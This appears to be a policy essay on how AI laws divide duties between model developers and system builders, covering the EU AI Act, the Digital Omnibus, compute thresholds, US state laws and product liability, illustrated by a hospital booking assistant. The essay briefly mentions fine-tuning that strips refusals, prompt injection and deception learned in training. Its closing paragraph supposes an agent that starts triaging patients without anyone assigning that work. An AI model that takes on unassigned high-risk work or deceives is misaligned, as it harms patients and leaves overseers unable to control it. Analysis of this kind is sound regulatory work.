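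Most official definitions of an AI model go back to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which borrowed from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the textbook, a model is a program's representation of the outside world, which the program can use to infer, for example, that food is going off in a closed fridge. A language model instead produces the answer itself. The OECD kept widening its definition to cover both meanings, and by 2024 a single OECD memorandum described a model in five different ways. The OECD wrote that it was deliberately leaving liability aside, but legislators then used its vocabulary to decide who owes which duties. California's definition of a model closely follows the OECD's wording for a system.

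Sun and colleagues propose a narrower definition for today's neural networks. A model is the trained parameters plus the architecture, the exact specification of how a computer applies them. A system is one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and whatever else the builder connects. To place a component, one asks whether it consists of numbers that training has set. Most of the booking assistant is then easy to sort:

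| Part of the assistant | Model or system | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, such as "fetch a receptionist if anyone mentions chest pain" | System | Text, with no trained numbers |
| Calendar tool and patient database | System | Ordinary software and data |
| Setting for how varied the replies are | System | Anyone can change it after training |
| Small add-on trained on the hospital's old messages | Model | Trained numbers that adjust the model's own |
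| Filter that blocks a list of banned words | System | Fixed rules |
| Filter that is itself a trained network | Unclear | Trained, but separate from the model |

Sun and colleagues say in one place that a trained filter can be part of the model, but elsewhere they treat all output filters and guardrails as parts of the system. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share their weights but not their safeguards, so whether they are one model or two depends on which definition applies. Another rule partly helps, since it counts trained parts as one model if they produce a single result together and can't do so alone. Under that rule, a filter that can judge a message by itself would be a second, smaller model inside the same system. Fable's probe remains a hard case because it reads the main model's internal calculations and can't work alone.

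The line between changing a model and changing the system around it is clearest for instructions, but that is also where it is least useful to a regulator judging danger. Rewriting the instructions leaves the model unchanged, yet OpenAI found that ChatGPT's instructions and scaffold could cut one kind of attack more than a hundredfold. Fine-tuning changes the model even when it only teaches the assistant to write shorter sentences.

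### Two disputes over the boundary

In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene materials for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model and sold subscriptions. They argued that the model could already produce explicit text and that the app merely exposed this ability. The prosecution pointed to the developers' own changes, including altered instructions, weakened safety constraints and a design that drew users into sexual conversations. The court agreed with the prosecution, and the developers appealed.

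Sun and colleagues say that their definitions lead to the same result, because the developers changed the system and left the model alone. The developers did change only the system, but the explicit text depended on both the model's ability and the app's instructions. The case against the developers rested on evidence that they had shaped the app to produce such text. A builder who had kept the default instructions and filters would have had a much better defence, even though the boundary between model and system would have been in the same place.

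Clearview AI, an American company, collected more than 50 billion images of faces from the internet and converted them into numerical codes. Customers could then upload a photograph and search for a match. Its settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union restricted access to the database of codes but left the company free to sell the face-matching algorithm without the database. Regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia objected to the whole process, including the collection of the images.

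Under the proposed distinction, Clearview's database is part of the system and its algorithm is part of the model. Sun and colleagues also assign complaints about training data to the model, because training data shape its parameters. Clearview trained its technology on scraped images, so restricting the database addressed only part of the complaint. The definitions help a court see which part of the product its order will reach, but they can't settle whether a code made from someone's face is legally biometric data.

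Sun and colleagues argue that companies can divide duties between themselves by contract, as long as some identifiable company bears each duty. Even a law with perfect definitions can fail to ensure this.

### How the EU divides the duties

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training. It must also give up-to-date documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. This documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own obligations. If the provider withholds required documentation, those companies can complain to the EU's AI Office. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation requirements unless the model poses systemic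 risk.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat the company that supplies a model as its provider, even when another company builds the system that uses it. But if the supplier has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU and a builder puts it into a product sold there anyway, the guidelines treat the builder as the model's provider. A small firm could therefore take on a frontier developer's duties for a model it can't inspect.

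A system's provider has heavy duties only if the system is "high-risk". The Act's high-risk categories cover uses such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, and AI in some regulated products, including medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data, arrange human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust. Few duties apply to other systems, though those that interact with people must generally be designed so that people know they are dealing with AI. By July 2026 the Commission had published draft guidelines on the high-risk categories and the transparency rules, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026).

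A hospital assistant that only moves appointments is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act, but emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the hospital adds a paragraph to the assistant's instructions telling it to rank emergency patients by urgency, Article 25 makes the hospital the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the system's purpose. The hospital would then have a provider's duties without having trained a model. Article 25 also applies to a company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

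Less deliberate changes are harder to classify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), written for the Brussels think tank CERRE with support from members including Apple and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical company that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. Some people in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates, then rank the candidates themselves. It isn't clear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. If the threshold were high, an employer could get most of a ranking from the assistant and avoid the duties by writing the final order by hand.

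### What the Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, is Regulation 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It came into force on 27 July 2026. Its best-known effect is to delay the deadlines for high-risk systems, which move to 2027 and 2028 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A hospital that turned its assistant into a triage tool today would therefore not yet face most of the duties.

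When someone becomes the new provider of a high-risk system, the original provider must help. The amended text, as given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, lists what this includes where relevant: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If the booking company put that in its contract and the hospital added triage anyway, the hospital would have the duties of a provider but no right to the information it needed to fulfil them.

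A separate paragraph requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, covering information, technical access and other help. The amended version lists AI models among the things supplied, so it applies to model developers. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements, but a small provider will probably accept whatever terms the developer offers.

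Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March, in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, that European Parliament officials wanted to extend the duty to cooperate to model providers and penalise those who broke it. This was their position before negotiations with the member states.

Supervision follows the same division between companies. If one company or group makes both the model and the system, the AI Office alone oversees the system, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). For the booking assistant, the AI Office would oversee the developer and national authorities would oversee the booking company, so each regulator would see only one side of a failure that might depend on both.

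### A third of the original compute

A company that modifies a model can become the provider of a new one. The Commission's test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it uses compute:

compute used for the modification > one third of the original training compute

For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. A fine-tune of 10^22 operations uses a thousandth of that, but it can still be a lot of training. For a model with 400 billion parameters, it means about 4 billion tokens, or 3 billion words, by the usual rule of thumb. This fine-tune would use about 0.03% of the original compute. In Howard's example, fine-tuning for about 0.03% of the original training time changed a Chinese model's answer about Taiwan. Sun and colleagues add that light fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

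| Change to the 3 × 10^25 model | Training compute | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions, tools or memory | None | No |
| Fine-tune that markedly changes behaviour | 10^22 | No |
| Retraining on about 5 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |

The first row is the most troubling. Better memory raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC Prize's puzzle games by 36 points without any training, so the compute test would not detect the improvement.

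If the modifier of a model with systemic risk can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the line becomes a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In the example, a modification of 5 × 10^24 would fall below the line if the modifier knew the original figure. If the developer had kept that figure secret, the same modification would fall above the line, and the modifier would have heavier duties.

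A modifier that crosses the line and becomes the new provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and carry out the same kinds of evaluation, risk reduction and security work as the original developer. Other modifiers need only document their changes and deal with the copyright and training data involved. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion at present.

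The Commission's compute threshold is defensible because compute is easy to count and because treating every fine-tune as a new model would overwhelm small companies with paperwork. The threshold is also only indicative, so the Commission could decide that a tiny modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk, for example by removing its refusals. Its page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes the guidelines as not legally binding, though they will guide enforcement. But a company that reads only the threshold will reasonably conclude that it has nothing to do.

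It may not even be clear who modified the model. The booking company might upload old messages to the developer's service, where the developer's computers fine-tune the model. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor, which points to the developer as the modifier. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that under the guidelines, fine-tuning by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model, however much compute it uses.

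Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must make sure that a model modified below the threshold still complies. If no company updates the documentation, the next builder will receive a description of the original model instead of the modified one it is using.

### The American state laws

California, New York and Illinois mostly avoid these questions by regulating only the developer. The booking company can read the developer's public transparency report, but SB 53 gives it no right to a list of failure modes, notice of an update or access for testing. The company also has no duty under SB 53 to tell the developer when something goes wrong.

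California counts fine-tuning towards a model's total compute, but on the most natural reading, a company becomes a frontier developer only through the compute it uses itself. Someone who spends 10^22 operations removing the refusals from another company's frontier model would be far below the 10^26 threshold.

This keeps thousands of small businesses out of a law about catastrophes, as intended. It leaves most ordinary failures of AI products to contracts, industry-specific rules and product liability law.

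### Engines, Teflon and models

Courts have long had to divide responsibility between the maker of a part and the maker of the finished product. In the United States, the component-parts doctrine, summarised in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), makes a supplier liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier was substantially involved in building the part into a product that became defective as a result.

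DuPont sold Teflon to a company called Vitek, which used it in jaw implants that broke down inside patients. In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled for DuPont because Teflon had many safe uses, Vitek had designed the implant, and DuPont had warned Vitek that it had not established that Teflon was suitable for that use. If suppliers of general-purpose materials were liable in such cases, they would have to become experts in every customer's business.

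Model developers can make a similar argument. They can say the booking company's design is at fault if it lets the assistant delete records that the assistant only needs to read. The argument is weaker if the developer's engineers helped design the product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother whose teenage son had died to pursue claims against Google as the supplier of a component of Character.AI's chatbot, partly because Google had allegedly helped integrate the model. The parties later agreed to settle, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

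The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and its definition of a component can include a digital service that the product needs in order to work. An injured patient could therefore sue both the booking company and the developer if a defect in the model made the assistant defective. If both are liable, she can recover the full amount from either. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the design of the assistant or from the booking company's instructions. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a product was defective if a company refuses.

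The directive covers the patient's losses but not the hospital's own. It applies to death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that isn't used professionally, so a hospital that loses its appointment records must rely on its contract.

Neither an engine nor Teflon is a very good comparison for a general-purpose model. An aircraft engine has its own certificate and stated operating limits, and the aircraft maker then has to show that the engine is safe in that aircraft. Engineers can also use a method described by McDermid and colleagues to work out how each known failure of a part would affect the whole machine. Nobody has a reliable list of the ways a language model fails, and the booking company can't see enough of the design to make one.

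The supplier's role also differs. DuPont had no further involvement in an implant after shipping the Teflon, and the Teflon didn't change. A developer that sells access to a model runs it every time a patient sends a message, and can replace it with a new version without the booking company doing anything. That is a good reason to expect more from the developer than courts expected from DuPont. It doesn't apply to a developer that has published its model's weights, because that developer no longer controls the copies.

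Teflon also doesn't take orders. Because of prompt injection, the safety of the finished product depends partly on strangers whom neither company has chosen.

### Who has to check the booking assistant

Suppose the developer replaces the model behind the booking assistant. The new version is better at almost everything, but it follows the instruction about chest pain less reliably. The old version fetched a receptionist 99.5% of the time and the new one does so 97% of the time. If 40 patients a month mention chest pain, the expected number of missed warnings rises from 0.2 a month to 1.2:

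40 × 0.005 = 0.2

40 × 0.03 = 1.2

The hospital used to miss one such patient every five months, and now it misses more than one a month.

The developer wouldn't find this in its own tests, because it has never seen the instruction. The hospital would notice only after several patients had gone without help. But the booking company could write 400 test messages and run them through both versions before switching. It should see about 2 failures from the old model and 12 from the new one. Writing the messages might take a day or two, and running them would cost very little.

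Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires the booking company to do this, as long as the assistant isn't high-risk. The law allocates other questions about the same product better:

| Question | Who is best placed to test it | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Can the bare model attack a hospital's network? | Developer | Developer, under frontier laws |
| Can the assistant erase patient records? | Booking company and hospital | Both, under privacy and health-data laws |
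| Does the assistant still obey the chest-pain instruction after an update? | Booking company | Nobody, under AI law |
| Do the assistant and the hospital's other software work safely together? | Hospital, with its suppliers' help | Often nobody |

"Nobody" in this table means that no one has a duty to check in advance. The booking company may well have promised reliability in its contract, and a court could find it negligent after an injury. That gives it a reason to test, though a small company may not know that the developer has changed the model. In the EU, the developer must update its documentation. Developers also commonly let customers stay on a dated version for a while, as a commercial service that the law does not require.

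Schnurr illustrates the last row with a hospital that uses four AI systems from different suppliers. All four are high-risk, and each has passed its own assessment. One estimates how risky surgery will be for each patient, and another uses that estimate to decide how sensitive its alarms should be on the ward afterwards. The first supplier then improves its estimates for elderly patients. The update probably doesn't count as a substantial modification, because the supplier had planned for it and had it assessed. But the risk scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward alarms may work less well even though nobody has changed them.

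The hospital is the only organisation that has all four systems. It could run old cases through the whole chain to check each update, if the suppliers announced their updates and let it test them first. It would still need help to work out which supplier had to fix a problem.

### Ways to close the gaps

CERRE (2025) had already called for the Act to pay more attention to the whole chain of companies, and for those companies to cooperate and share information more after a product goes on sale. The cheapest improvement would be to extend some of what the amended Article 25 promises to every builder, not just those with high-risk systems. A developer can write one list of known failure modes and send it to all its customers. It can also announce updates a month ahead and keep the old version running in the meantime, except when fixing an urgent security flaw. Individual access for testing costs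 far more, so it makes sense to reserve it for high-risk systems.

Developers might answer with hundreds of pages of vague warnings, as drug companies sometimes do in their leaflets. A list would be more useful if it covered only failures the developer had measured, with the rate for each. The developer would also have to leave out details that would help attackers.

System builders also have to pass information to model developers. If 200 companies each see a particular failure once a year, each may dismiss it as a fluke. A developer that received all 200 reports would get about four a week and could look for a common cause. Providers of models with systemic risk already have to track and report serious incidents, including harm that a model causes indirectly, but they often can't know about such harm unless a builder tells them. The Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to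 report serious incidents to the authorities, so requiring them to inform the developer as well would add little work.

The obvious objection to having builders report failures to model developers is confidentiality. A hospital shouldn't send patients' messages to an AI company, and a builder may not want its main supplier, which may also be a competitor, to learn where its product fails. Reports could leave out the patients' words and cover only serious harm or repeated failures. Some builders would still say nothing for fear of being sued.

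Simply lowering the one-third threshold for modified models would be a mistake. A threshold low enough to cover a fine-tune of 10^22 operations would also cover many harmless ones, and it would still miss modifications made by adding tools or instructions. It would be better to base duties on what the modification did. Anyone who commercially supplies a modified version of a model with systemic risk could be required to rerun a short public set of safety tests and publish the results beside the original ones. Heavier duties would follow if the safeguards had become much weaker or a dangerous capability had appeared. Criminals would ignore the rule, and a short set of tests would miss some dangers, but honest companies would at least find out if they had accidentally removed a safeguard.

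*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a law journal article, uses four principles to divide duties: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. For the chest-pain instruction, all four point to the booking company as responsible, because it wrote the instruction, can foresee the danger, earns money from the product and can run the test. For deception that a model learned in training, control and capability both point to the developer. The principles are less helpful when they conflict. For example, a small builder may control a dangerous feature and profit from it but have no one on staff who can assess it. One answer is that the builder shouldn't sell the feature until it has hired or borrowed someone who can.

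Agents raise a problem that none of these proposals fully solves. Article 25 assumes that somebody decides to change what a system is for, but Schnurr points out that an agent with access to an organisation's software might begin doing high-risk work that nobody had assigned to it. The booking assistant, trying to fill cancelled slots sensibly, could start offering them first to the patients whose messages sounded most urgent, and so become a triage system without anyone having decided that it should. The booking company is the natural one to hold responsible, because it decided which records the assistant could read and which appointments it could move. But this works only if the company can see from its logs that the assistant has started to choose between patients.
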